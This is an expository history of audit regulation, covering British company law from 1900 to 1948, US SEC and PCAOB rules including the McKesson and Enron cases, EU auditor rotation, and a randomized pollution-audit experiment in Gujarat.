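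The rule had merits. After a collapse, the entry that mattered is obvious, and a judge may forget how many innocent ones surrounded it. Lindley accepted the warning against being wise after the event, and the court did not make Theobald repay the dividend on the 1890 accounts because nobody had proved that he knew, or should have known, how bad the bank's position already was. Cost also supported the rule. The auditor of the Irish Woollen Company, whose case reached the Irish Court of Appeal in 1900, received £40 for an audit that included monthly checks, which was too little to insure the company against all fraud as well.

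When an auditor has a duty to look further only if something seems suspicious, that duty depends on how much the auditor has already examined. In London and General Bank, Lindley said that where nothing seemed wrong "very little inquiry" would be enough, and that businessmen checked a few items at random and assumed the rest were correct. If ten of 1,000 vouchers are false, an auditor who picks 20 at random has about an 18% chance of drawing a false one, and one who picks 200 has about an 89% chance. The first auditor will usually find nothing suspicious and so have no duty to look further. In Kingston, comparing the quantities would have raised suspicion, but the court required the comparison only of an auditor who was already suspicious.

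A trusted insider who prepares the auditor's evidence is well placed to commit fraud and can avoid suspicion by keeping tidy records. Pixley describes a savings bank manager at Sudbury who hid his thefts partly by leaving deposits out of the cash book. An auditor who read only the cash book would see nothing odd. In the Irish Woollen case, Lord Justice Holmes said that an auditor need not look for information outside the company or communicate with its customers or creditors. So auditors had no general duty to use one of the cheapest checks on an insider, writing to a supplier to ask how much the company owed.

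Opinion on Kingston was divided. *The Duties of Auditors*, a July 1896 editorial in New Zealand's Hawke's Bay Herald, reported that one London newspaper thought the decision had turned auditors into mere counting machines. The Herald defended the decision because accountants could not be expected to be experts on the value of stock and machinery. This is a good reason not to make auditors value cotton, but it does not excuse them from comparing the weights in one of the company's books with those in another, which required no knowledge of cotton prices and was the sort of work an accountant was trained to do.

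The courts based much of their idea of reasonable care on what auditors and businessmen already did. Lindley was pleased that Theobald's view of his duty in investigating the books matched his own, and he excused the Kingston auditors partly because their critics relied on a test that "never occurred to anyone" before the fraud was discovered. Holmes accepted Pixley's opinion on how to treat trade discounts, and Pixley says judges often referred to his book. This kept the standard practical, and judges had few better sources. But if auditors as a group neglected a useful check, a court was unlikely to find any one of them negligent for omitting it. Checking stock was one such check, and it did not become standard in the United States until after the McKesson and Robbins fraud of the late 1930s.

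## Compulsory audit without qualified auditors in Britain, 1900 to 1948

Parliament made yearly audits compulsory again for most British companies, though not for banks, in the *Companies Act 1900*. The Act followed an 1895 committee report on preventing fraud in the formation and management of companies. Its audit sections took much of their wording from the optional articles of 1856:

- Each company appointed one or more auditors at its annual general meeting.
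- Directors and officers of the company could not be its auditors.
- Auditors had access to the books, accounts and vouchers.
- Auditors reported to the shareholders whether, in their opinion, the balance sheet gave "a true and correct view" of the company's affairs "as shown by the books of the company".

Auditors therefore had fairly good access, but the Act defined independence only in part. Like the 1879 Act for banks, it left out the 1856 bar on people with an interest in the company's transactions, so a company's main supplier or its chairman's private clerk could audit it. In May 1918 an MP asked whether chartered accountants who belonged to a stock exchange could audit companies whose shares traded there. Such an auditor would learn a company's results before other traders did. The minister replied that the choice of auditor was up to the shareholders (Hansard, 1918).

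Section 133 of the Companies Act 1929, reprinted in the manual *Secretarial practice*, extended the disqualification to partners and employees of a company's officers. This extension did not apply to private companies, so a director of one could still have his own clerk audit it.

The 1900 Act did not require auditors to have any training or other evidence of competence, or to own shares in the company. Its section on the qualification of directors required them only to own however many shares the company's own rules called for. A director who went on acting without those shares owed the company £5 a day.

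### Two committees that saw no need for a qualification

In February 1918 the Board of Trade appointed a Company Law Amendment Committee under Lord Wrenbury. The committee considered whether auditors should need a professional qualification and made no recommendation. It wrote, "We have not traced any mischief which requires remedy in the matter" (quoted in *Development of the statutory financial audit*).

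This is worth taking seriously partly because Sir William Plender, a leading accountant, sat on the committee. A qualification rule would have sent work to his profession, so he had no obvious motive to play down the harm that amateurs did. The profession thought training mattered. The 1918 edition of Pixley's manual has a passage headed "Auditors should be trained for their duties".

The committee also considered deleting "as shown by the books" from the auditor's report, but thought this "highly inexpedient indeed, we may say impossible". It believed the London and General Bank and Kingston Cotton Mill judgments had already clearly defined the auditor's responsibility. This conclusion deserves less trust because the phrase limited what accountants had to answer for. Another member, the shipowner Sir Owen Philipps, also had reason to prefer a narrow audit. He later stood trial, as Lord Kylsant,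 over his company's accounts.

The next Company Law Amendment Committee (1926), under the barrister Wilfrid Greene, found the law on auditors' powers and duties generally satisfactory. It was sceptical of new prohibitions, much as Robert Lowe had been in 1856, and complained that the idea of stopping fraud by Act of Parliament "dies hard".

These findings are decent evidence that a law can omit competence requirements for auditors without obvious harm if a profession already supplies the market. When the 1900 law made audits compulsory, more companies needed auditors, but auditors who had passed professional exams were already available. The 1844 law also set no competence requirements, and the results were much worse because no such profession existed yet.

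There is less evidence about small companies, which were the most likely to use an unqualified auditor. A committee in London would seldom have heard about a bad audit of a family firm. Neither committee's finding shows that auditors were examining the right things.

### How the Royal Mail company turned losses into profits

Kylsant was chairman of the Royal Mail Steam Packet Company, which became the world's largest shipping group when it bought the White Star Line in 1927. The company had done well in the First World War, when the government paid to use its ships, and had set money aside for wartime taxes. After paying those taxes, it had about £1 million of this money left. Profits fell steeply in the early 1920s, and from 1926 the directors used old reserves to supplement the company's income without making this clear to shareholders.

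A secret reserve is easiest to follow with invented figures. Suppose a company expects to owe £10,000 in tax but sets aside £40,000, and the following year takes the surplus back as income:

| | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Trading result | £100,000 profit | £20,000 loss |
| Tax actually due | −£10,000 | £0 |
| Surplus set aside or taken back | −£30,000 | +£30,000 |
| Reported profit | £60,000 | £10,000 |

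In the good year the company looks poorer than it is, which many accountants regarded as prudent. In the bad year it reports a profit although it lost money. Yet the balance sheet is more accurate at the end of the bad year, because it no longer overstates what the company owes by £30,000, as it did a year earlier. An auditor who has to give an opinion only on the balance sheet can honestly approve it, while the shareholders have no idea that the business is losing money.

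Royal Mail did this on a large scale. For 1927 it reported a profit of £478,000 despite a trading loss of £507,000. It might have continued longer had it not asked the Treasury in 1929 for more time to repay government loans. The Treasury first sent Sir William McLintock, an accountant whom Hansard (1926) lists as a member of the Greene committee, to examine the accounts. McLintock found that the company had earned no trading profit since 1925. He put the combined losses of Royal Mail and its subsidiaries at £804,663 for 1926 and £630,309 for 1927. The Treasury could get these figures because it could refuse the company's request, and the shareholders had no comparable power.

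### Why the jury acquitted the auditor

Prosecutors charged Kylsant in 1931 with deceiving shareholders in the annual reports for 1926 and 1927, and charged the auditor, Harold Morland, with aiding and abetting him. Kylsant also faced a charge over a 1928 prospectus inviting the public to lend to the company. The jury acquitted both men over the annual reports but convicted Kylsant over the prospectus, and the judge sentenced him to a year in prison.

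Juries do not give reasons, but Morland had a strong defence based on what accountants customarily disclosed. He did not need to claim that he had missed the transfers. Plender, by then Lord Plender, testified that companies of the highest standing drew on secret reserves without disclosing it. McLintock, whose own report had exposed the losses, agreed in cross-examination that there was a case for the practice. The Hokitika Guardian (1931) reported the argument of Morland's counsel that if Morland was guilty, every accountant in the world was in the same position.

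The accounts had also given a hint by mentioning "an adjustment of taxation reserves", which the appeal judgment called "a somewhat abstruse expression", according to an extract published by Tax Management India. The Court of Appeal had held in 1895 that an auditor must convey information to shareholders, and these words do not seem to have done so. But that ruling came in a claim for money, not a criminal trial like Morland's.

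Mr Justice Wright told the jury that Morland had no motive for deceit, according to *Lord Kylsant Sentenced*, a report in New Zealand's Taranaki Daily News. An auditor who hopes to be reappointed does have a motive to defer to the chairman, but that is very different from a motive for fraud. The same report describes people cheering Morland in the street.

A qualification rule would not have helped the shareholders, because Morland was a chartered accountant following his profession's custom. The larger problem was the scope of the audit. Royal Mail had a royal charter, so the Companies Acts may not have governed its audit directly, but those Acts had the same weakness. Section 134 of the 1929 Act required auditors to report on "the accounts examined by them" and on every balance sheet. It did not specify which accounts they had to examine, and it required an opinion only on the balance sheet.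 An auditor could therefore leave the profit and loss account out of his opinion, although many investors cared most about that account.

Before the trial began, the MP Chuter Ede had asked the government to work out with the accountants' societies a form of certificate that would protect the public. He suggested that the government forbid auditors to attach certificates to company accounts until that form was settled (Hansard, 1931). Like Sir John Easthope in 1849, he evidently thought a misleading certificate was worse than none.

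Parliament took another sixteen years to change the law, but companies began to disclose their use of secret reserves before then. A failed prosecution seems to have changed practice in the 1930s more than any statute did, presumably because few auditors wanted to be the next to argue in court that the practice was common.

### The Cohen report and the Acts of 1947 and 1948

The government asked for another review of company law in 1943. The Committee on Company Law Amendment (1945), under Mr Justice Cohen, pointed out that anyone could still be an auditor unless the Act disqualified him. It proposed that auditors should belong to designated professional bodies, which could expel members for misconduct. It also recognised that an auditor might fear losing his position.

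The trade journal The Accountant predicted that the committee's report would "leave its mark indelibly on the history of company law", as quoted in *Corporatism and unavoidable imperatives*, Noguchi and Edwards's (2004) study of the English chartered institute's evidence to the committee. In October 1945 the government accepted the report's recommendations in full and asked companies to follow them before legislation arrived (Hansard, 1945).

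Parliament enacted the changes in 1947 and consolidated them in the Companies Act 1948. The auditor's report now had to cover the profit and loss account too, with an opinion on whether the accounts gave "a true and fair view". Accounts that hid a transfer from secret reserves could not meet that test, so the company in the invented example would have to show the £30,000 as such a transfer. The opinion no longer included the words "as shown by the books", which Wrenbury's committee had thought impossible to remove. Cohen's committee gave no reason for preferring "fair" to "correct", according to *Development of the statutory financial audit*.

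The reform also made it harder to drop an auditor quietly. A retiring auditor kept the post unless the meeting voted to replace him or expressly not to reappoint him. Anyone proposing this had to give the company 28 days' notice, and the company had to send the auditor a copy.

When the House of Lords debated this clause in March 1947, the peers worried mainly about the directors. Lord Saltoun objected that the owner of a single share could put the board "in a hole" by proposing to remove its auditor, and Lord Maugham asked how the directors would find a replacement in time (Hansard, 1947). They took it for granted that the directors would choose the auditor, even though the shareholders elected him to check on the directors.

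### A minimum standard and a monopoly

Under the 1948 Act an auditor had to belong to a body recognised by the Board of Trade or obtain the Board's individual authorisation. This requirement covered every company that sold shares to the public, but exempt private companies, broadly small family firms, could still appoint anyone who was not otherwise disqualified.

The Board chose the bodies largely by precedent. According to a minister in Hansard (1967), the main consideration was that the Treasury already appointed their members as "public auditors" of provident societies and industrial assurance. Cohen's committee had taken this as a sign of the right qualifications for company auditors. This made the list quick to draw up, but it relied on an earlier choice made for a different kind of organisation. The 1947 bill also limited the Board at first to bodies established in Great Britain, and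 the government had to amend it so that the Board could recognise the Irish chartered institute, whose members already practised in Britain.

Accountants outside the recognised bodies feared for their livelihoods, and sympathetic members raised their complaints in Parliament. The bill protected people who had been in practice by 18 July 1945, when many accountants were still in the armed forces. Lord De L'Isle and Dudley argued for returning servicemen, and the government gave them until the start of 1947 to be in practice. Others had pointed out that people could learn the work well over years in an accountant's office without ever qualifying.

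The President of the Board of Trade, Sir Stafford Cripps, accepted this in July (Hansard, 1947). He opened individual authorisation to people with adequate experience of this kind and to everyone already in practice when the Act passed. He noted that a draft Public Accountants Bill from the accountancy bodies had a similar provision. Another MP asked what the government intended to do with that bill but received no answer.

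These concessions were fair to people who had already built careers, but they did little to keep the market open. The protection for existing practitioners would end as they retired. The experience route lasted longer, but it required employment by a member of a recognised body, so newcomers still needed incumbents to hire them. In October 1976, MPs were still arguing over whether to admit an excluded association that had worked to raise its examination standards (Hansard, 1976). To be admitted, it needed standards equivalent to those of the bodies already on the list.

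The monopoly's one real advantage was that it made professional discipline a much more serious threat. Before 1948 an expelled accountant lost his title and probably some clients, but he could legally go on auditing any company that would have him. After 1948 expulsion could end his right to audit public companies. But his colleagues decided whether to expel him, and many of them may have shared the habits in question, so a disciplinary panel of eminent accountants in 1930 would probably have cleared Morland.

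The qualification rule seems worth having, though its benefits were probably modest, because larger companies mostly used professionals already and two committees had found no harm that it would remedy. The wider audit scope and the new audit opinion, by contrast, addressed what had gone wrong at Royal Mail.

Even then, the law gave auditors loose criteria for measuring profit, and companies could account for similar transactions in widely different ways. Rolls Razor, a washing-machine company, went into liquidation in the 1960s owing about £3.2 million, although its last accounts had shown profits of £400,000 and net assets of about £1.6 million. In 1970 the English chartered institute set up a committee to write accounting standards, so the profession, which by then controlled entry to auditing, also began to write the rules auditors used to judge accounts.

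## Delegated rules and audit oversight in the United States and Europe, 1933 to 2014

After the stock market crash of 1929, the US Congress made audits compulsory for companies that offered securities to the public. The Securities Act of 1933 required an "independent public or certified accountant" to certify their accounts. Congress did not define "independent", but it gave the power to do so to the Federal Trade Commission and, from 1934, to the new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

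### How Congress chose private auditors

The first draft of the bill did not require outside audits. A representative of the profession asked the Senate committee to add the requirement, according to *The Independent Accountant and the SEC* (Barr, 1959), a speech by the SEC's chief accountant. The representative was Colonel A. H. Carter, president of the New York State Society of Certified Public Accountants. According to the SEC's *Staff Report on Auditor Independence* (1994), Carter explained that public accountants check the work of a company's own controller. When Senator Barkley asked, "Who audits you?", Carter replied, "Our conscience."

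The senators also considered having government staff do the audits. Witnesses from the profession said private accountants would do the work better and more cheaply, and Congress agreed. Carter's view of the costs deserves some suspicion, because the law he was asking for would bring his members a great deal of business. But 85% of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had independent auditors, while the government would have had to recruit a large staff of its own. Accountants later argued over whether Congress's choice meant that auditors should not act as agents of the government. The introduction to Wiesen (1978), a study of the legislative history, concludes that both sides overstated the choice's significance.

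Accountants would probably have produced a weak definition of independence if Congress had left it to them. In 1932 the profession rejected a resolution stating that serving as both auditor and director of a company tends to destroy the auditor's independence. The Federal Trade Commission issued a much stricter rule on 6 July 1933, 40 days after the Act. The Commission would not normally treat accountants as independent if they had "any interest, directly or indirectly" in the company, or were connected with it as an officer, employee, promoter, underwriter or director.

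The Commission let the states decide who was competent by recognising any accountant entitled to practise under the law of his home state. After the McKesson and Robbins scandal, TIME's article *Accounting* reported that the country's approximately 17,000 certified public accountants had passed rigorous examinations, but that their functions were otherwise "virtually unregulated by law".

### From gold mines to Rule 2-01

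The SEC worked out much of what independence meant through small cases. In the first, in 1936, it ruled that the accountants of Cornucopia Gold Mines were not independent, although nobody questioned the accounts themselves. The accountants had certified that they had "the usual relationship of independent accountants to their client". But they received a fixed fee plus 1% of the company's metal sales for a year, and their employee who did the audit was also the company's comptroller and owned some of its shares.

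Barr describes several attempts to get around the rule. In a 1937 case, a partner in an accounting firm had taken his fee in a mining company's stock. An associate whom the company paid in cash therefore signed the balance sheet jointly with the firm. The SEC rejected this because any firm could have evaded the rule the same way. In another case that year, an accountant testified that he generally did what his clients asked. At Interstate Hosiery Mills, the audit supervisor had kept some of the client's books without his firm's knowledge and falsified them.

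The SEC mostly avoided judging an accountant's character. In a 1941 case it said that its rules guarded against "impalpable and unprovable biases" as well as deliberate lies. This approach was sensible because the SEC could disqualify an auditor who owned shares in a client without having to prove, or even allege, dishonesty.

The SEC changed the wording of the financial-interest test repeatedly. In 1936 it limited the ban to "substantial" interests, which matched a resolution the accountants' institute had passed in 1934. The SEC moved the test into Rule 2-01 of its accounting regulations in 1940 and deleted "substantial" in 1950. By the 1960s the rule barred "any direct financial interest or any material indirect financial interest", so an auditor could not own a single share in a client but could own part of a fund that held a few. The SEC could make all these changes without a new law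 from Congress, which made it easy to correct mistakes but also easy to adopt the profession's looser test in 1936.

The rule did not treat the audit fee as a disqualifying interest, although a large client's fees could be worth far more to an auditor than a few shares. The SEC did act in cases of extreme dependence on fees. In 1993 it barred an accountant who earned about 75% of his income from his only audit client, and let him apply to return after 18 months.

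### McKesson and Robbins: stock that did not exist

In December 1938 the New York Stock Exchange suspended trading in McKesson and Robbins, a drug company. Its president, who called himself Frank Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had convictions for commercial fraud. He ran the crude drug department, which reported a healthy profit every year on foreign trade that did not exist. His accomplices, some of them outside the company and using assumed names, helped create the records. According to TIME, the company recorded the department's profits as more stock and more money owed by customers.

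The company's accounts included about $10 million of fictitious stock and overstated the money customers owed it by more than $8 million. Henselmann and Hofmann calculate in *Case 1* that the fictitious items made up over 20% of the assets the company claimed at the end of 1937.

The auditors, Price, Waterhouse & Co., had followed accepted practice. American auditors did not usually watch a company count its stock. They argued that they were not qualified to identify or measure it, and relied on written statements from the managers instead. They also had no general obligation to ask customers to confirm their debts. The English Court of Appeal had excused the auditors of the Kingston Cotton Mill on much the same grounds in 1896.

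The SEC was less forgiving and found that the auditors had not shown the "vigilance, inquisitiveness, and analysis of the evidence" that professional work required. It also found that regular inspection of stock and confirmation of receivables would have exposed the fraud. These findings appear in *Furthering Our Special Relationship*, a speech by a member of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which now regulates American auditors. Price Waterhouse had replied that Coster decided the scope of the audit, which was a poor excuse but accurate. Coster appointed the auditors by letter near the end of each year, and they addressed their report to him. The other directors, with rare exceptions, had no part in arranging the audit and did not know what the letter or the report contained.

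The profession quickly revised audit procedure. A committee of the American Institute of Accountants reported in May 1939, and the Institute approved a modified version in September. In October it published *Extensions of Auditing Procedure* (1939), the first of a series of statements on how to audit. Auditors now had to attend stocktaking and write to the company's customers to confirm what they owed, where this was practicable and reasonable. The SEC's report followed in 1940. It supported the wider procedures and told auditors to include management's activities in their work. In 1941 the SEC began requiring auditors to state in their certificates whether they had followed generally accepted auditing standards, but it left the profession to write those standards.

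The American accountants acted quickly while a federal regulator was holding public hearings about them and might have written the rules itself. English accountants had faced no comparable threat after Kingston. Delegation to the profession worked well in the American case because the regulator could take back the power to write the rules.

The SEC also recommended that a committee of outside directors nominate the auditors and arrange the terms of their work. This would have addressed Coster's control over the audit. By 1979 about 82% of the companies in an SEC sample had an audit committee, but Congress did not require such committees to appoint auditors until 2002.

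### The profession's defence of consulting

Accounting firms had sold advice to the companies they audited since before the 1933 Act. In 1925 Arthur Andersen, who founded the firm of that name, urged accountants to seek "newer and broader fields of service to business management". Selling advice to an audit client gives an auditor more fees to lose and can leave the firm reviewing its own work.

Pressure for stricter oversight grew in the 1970s, after the Penn Central railway went bankrupt. The congressional Metcalf Report proposed an independent body to set audit standards and review audits, according to *In the Arena*, a PCAOB board member's speech to accounting academics. The profession resisted, and Congress did not create the body. Instead, accounting firms reviewed each other, and a Public Oversight Board funded by the profession oversaw the reviews.

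From 1978, the SEC required companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for non-audit services, as a percentage of the audit fee. Accounting firms complained that this had caused an unwarranted drop in business, and some companies had set arbitrary limits on such fees. The SEC then reviewed about 1,200 company filings and found that in 1980, 92% of the companies had bought non-audit services from their auditors, but only 3% had paid more for those services than for the audit. By early 1982, the SEC had withdrawn both the disclosure rule and its guidance on the subject.

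According to the SEC's staff report, there was no evidence that investors used the disclosed figures or that non-audit work had impaired auditors' independence. An inquiry set up by the accountants' institute had also found no evidence of harm, except from helping clients to recruit executives. This lack of evidence is weak support for dropping the disclosure rule, because when an auditor gives way on a doubtful figure to protect a consulting contract, usually nobody else knows. Evidence would therefore be scarce even if the problem were common. Dropping company-by-company disclosure also made such cases harder to detect.

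In 1994 the SEC's staff again saw no need for new laws or rules. They noted that 96% of audit clients in 1992 had paid their auditors no more than a quarter of the audit fee for other services, compared with 74% of the companies sampled in 1980. But the earlier figures included tax work and the later ones apparently did not, which may explain the improvement. By then consulting brought in 46% of Arthur Andersen's revenue, though much of this came from companies it did not audit.

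The rules on disclosing auditor departures lasted longer. From 1971 a company had to report serious disagreements with its former auditor over the accounts or the audit. The SEC later extended this to resolved disagreements and cut the time for reporting a change of auditor to five business days. The former auditor could dispute the company's version in a letter that the company had to file. These rules made it riskier to dismiss an auditor for finding a problem, but did not prevent it. Britain adopted a similar rule in 1976, under which the departing auditor's statement went to creditors as well as shareholders.

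According to Saul, a former president of the American Stock Exchange, the SEC had moved auditing and financial reporting to the top of its agenda by late 1998. In 2000, the year before the audit failure at Enron came to light, the SEC tightened its auditor independence rules and again required companies to disclose the fees they paid their auditors.

### Arthur Andersen's ties to Enron

Enron, an energy-trading company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its losses. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning about $25 million a year for the audit and another $27 million for other services, according to a law professor quoted in the Project On Government Oversight's *Accounting's Big Lie*. The firm expected its income from Enron to double to $100 million. Andersen also did internal audit work for Enron, which meant checking the company's controls on its behalf, so the firm was assessing its own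 work when it audited Enron as an outsider.

Andersen had found at least some of the problems. In its audit of the 1997 accounts, it proposed corrections that would have cut Enron's income for the year from $105 million to $54 million. Enron declined to make them, and Andersen approved the accounts anyway. Under the formula for audit quality, these errors were in scope and Andersen found them, but it did not report them to shareholders.

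Enron already had an audit committee, and in 1999 Andersen told its members that some of the company's accounting practices "push limits", but recommended no change. *Development of the statutory financial audit* quotes a Senate investigation's finding that no board member objected or asked for a second opinion. The investigators also blamed the board for failing to protect the auditor's independence, because the board had let Andersen do internal audit and consulting work.

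The $25 million audit fee gave Andersen a strong motive for leniency, as did the $27 million in non-audit fees. The career of David Duncan, the partner in charge, depended heavily on this one client. Andersen would have lost a great deal by quarrelling with Enron even if it had done no consulting for the company.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after the telecommunications company WorldCom had also admitted to false accounts. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), much like the body that the Metcalf Report had proposed. Only two of its five members may be certified public accountants, and most of its money comes from a levy on public companies and securities brokers. The SEC approves its rules and budget. The PCAOB has four main tasks:

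- **Registration.** A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a public company.
- **Standards.** The PCAOB sets auditing standards for these audits, which the profession used to write for itself.
- **Inspection.** Its staff examine parts of selected audits. They visit firms that audit more than 100 public companies every year, and other firms at least once every three years.
- **Discipline.** It can investigate firms and individuals, fine them, and bar them from auditing public companies.

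The Act also requires an audit committee of independent directors to appoint, pay and oversee the auditor, which managers such as Coster used to do. It bans auditors from providing bookkeeping, systems design, valuation, internal audit and several other services to companies they audit, and the committee must approve any other services in advance. The lead partner on an audit and the partner who reviews the work must hand over to others after five years, though the firm can stay. A firm cannot audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year.

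These rules would have stopped Andersen from doing Enron's internal audit, but not from earning $25 million a year for the outside audit. The Project On Government Oversight, a campaigning group, argues that auditors cannot be independent while the company they audit chooses and pays them. It would consider having a third party assign auditors, which a later experiment with pollution audits tested. The group's objection is fair but understates what changed, because an audit committee, though it answers to the same company as the managers, does not usually prepare the figures and has less reason to hide errors in them. How much this helps depends on the directors, and Enron's outside directors did very little.

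The new regulator was also slow to write its own standards. It started with those it inherited from the profession. About twenty years later, the board member acknowledged in the speech on audit committees that many were over 40 years old.

### Evidence from inspections and partner rotation

PCAOB inspections show that many audits are still poor. In 2022 deficiencies increased in nearly every category of audit firm, and more firms signed off accounts without enough evidence. In 2024 inspectors visited 171 firms and reviewed parts of 803 audits. They found that firms lacked sufficient evidence for their opinions in 39% of those audits, down from 46% in 2023.

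Inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier audits, so the 39% figure cannot be applied to all audits. The accounts may also have been right despite a deficient audit, in which case the auditor was lucky. Year-to-year changes are hard to interpret because inspectors may choose different audits or become stricter.

The board member who addressed the academics thinks that audit quality has "improved dramatically" over twenty years and gives inspections much of the credit, though a regulator has an interest in saying so. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) provides better evidence. It compares foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not because their governments refused to let American inspectors in. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that clients might fail and reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls.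 The two groups had not differed noticeably before inspections began. This is decent evidence that the prospect of inspection makes auditors more careful, although countries that refused access may have differed in other ways.

Inspection also gives auditors a reason to cheat. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty and admitted that senior staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Its auditors had also shared answers to internal training exams. The largest firms presumably had many people who could have passed honestly, so the episode suggests that even well-qualified auditors need oversight.

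The evidence for partner rotation is weaker. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) used PCAOB data and found no evidence that audit quality generally declined the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved it. One possible reason is that a new partner belongs to the same firm, which still wants to keep the client and may not want to admit that its earlier audits were wrong.

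### Europe's turn to firm rotation

The European Community began by regulating auditors' competence. Its 1984 directive on auditors dealt only with who could be approved to carry out statutory audits, so member states could require a qualified auditor without having much of a system for checking the work.

After Enron and a large fraud at the Italian food company Parmalat, a new EU directive in 2006 added rules on independence, regular outside checks on audit quality, and public oversight. It was strictest for "public-interest entities", meaning listed companies, banks and insurers. These had to have an audit committee, and their lead audit partners had to rotate after at most seven years. Member states also had to prevent "low-balling", in which a firm offers a cheap audit and recovers the money through other services. The directive left much of the detail to national governments. In 2004,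 160 years after its first general audit law, Britain had made it an offence for a company's officers to withhold information from auditors.

Banks that were in serious trouble received clean audit reports before and during the 2008 financial crisis. In 2011 the European Commission proposed much stronger rules for public-interest entities, but the law that emerged in 2014 was considerably weaker:

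| | Commission's 2011 proposal | 2014 reform |
|---|---|---|
| Longest term for one audit firm | Six years, or nine if two firms audit jointly | Ten years; member states may allow 20 after a public tender, or 24 with joint audits |
| Other services for audit clients | A complete ban; large firms must also separate audit from other work | A list of banned services, and a cap on fees for the rest |
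| Supervision | Coordinated through the European markets regulator | National regulators, cooperating through a committee |

The cap limits fees for permitted non-audit services to 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. If that average were $25 million, the limit would be $17.5 million, well below the $27 million that Andersen earned from Enron for non-audit work. But a firm can still earn substantial fees from these services.

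Firm rotation is meant to reduce the auditor's hope of reappointment, which bans on shareholdings and consulting do little to reduce. If an auditor earns €1 million a year and must leave after ten years, it risks up to €8 million of future fees if it loses the client over a dispute at the end of year two, but only €1 million at the end of year nine. The auditor also knows that another firm will soon look at its work. The option to stay for 20 years weakens both effects, because an auditor in its ninth year may hope to win the tender for another ten years.

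Rotation also has a drawback, since the new firm has to learn the business. Italy had required listed companies to change audit firms every nine years long before the European reform. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that new auditors there charged less in the first year despite working more hours, then made up for it with higher fees later. The quality of clients' reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. Researchers can only estimate earnings quality indirectly, and the study could not easily measure frauds deterred by the prospect of a new auditor. Still, the findings give some reason to doubt that frequent rotation improves audits on balance. Under the six-year limit proposed in 2011, companies would have spent about half their time with an auditor still learning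 the business.

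## Pollution audits in Gujarat and breast implant certification in Europe, 1996 to 2021

It is hard to tell which company audit rules work, because legislators have usually changed several at once after a scandal. Two schemes outside company law make it easier to examine one rule at a time. In Gujarat, India, researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories, while the auditors kept taking the same measurements. In Europe, medical device certifiers had expert staff and wide powers of access, but the law did not clearly require them to use the powers that would have exposed a maker of fraudulent breast implants.

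### Qualified auditors whom the plants chose and paid

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, because government inspections seemed to be failing. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the scheme and an experiment to reform it.

The court set careful requirements for auditors' competence. Each audit team had four members, with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and at least two needed a year's experience in environmental management. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator, recertified teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. The audits also had a clear scope. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled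 its air and water, and reported to the plant and the regulator in a fixed format.

The rules on auditor independence barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but the plant still hired and paid the auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost an estimated 40,000 rupees. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the samples they reported.

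Everyone involved seems to have known that the audit reports were unreliable. The regulator thought them unusable and gave most of them only a cursory review. Industry then asked the High Court, unsuccessfully, to abolish the audits on the grounds that the regulator did not follow them up.

### The reformed audits

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. For 2009 and 2010 the researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

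- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the tests and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These colleges were not allowed to audit this class of plant themselves, so they were not competing for the work.
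- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Even if a college checks each visit with only a 20% probability, independently of the others, there is about an 89% chance that it will repeat at least one of ten visits for which an auditor invented the readings.

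Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not know they might be checked. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, and put 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Auditors apparently preferred a figure that passed without looking suspiciously good. They reported some very clean plants as only just compliant, presumably because making up a figure cost less than measuring.

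Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut such reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some cheating continued under the new rules. For airborne particles, auditors reported 39% of readings as just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% in that range.

Nine audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Duflo and her colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets of rules and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules. This is the study's best evidence that independence was the problem, because a firm's technical knowledge was the same at both groups of plants.

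### Cleaner water from the dirtiest plants

The researchers also measured pollution at plants in both groups about six months after the last audits. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic matter in wastewater, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment, compared with a legal limit of 30.

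Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The estimated average reduction depends partly on a few plants under the old rules that had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, it fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the extreme readings were genuine because the same plants had polluted heavily before.

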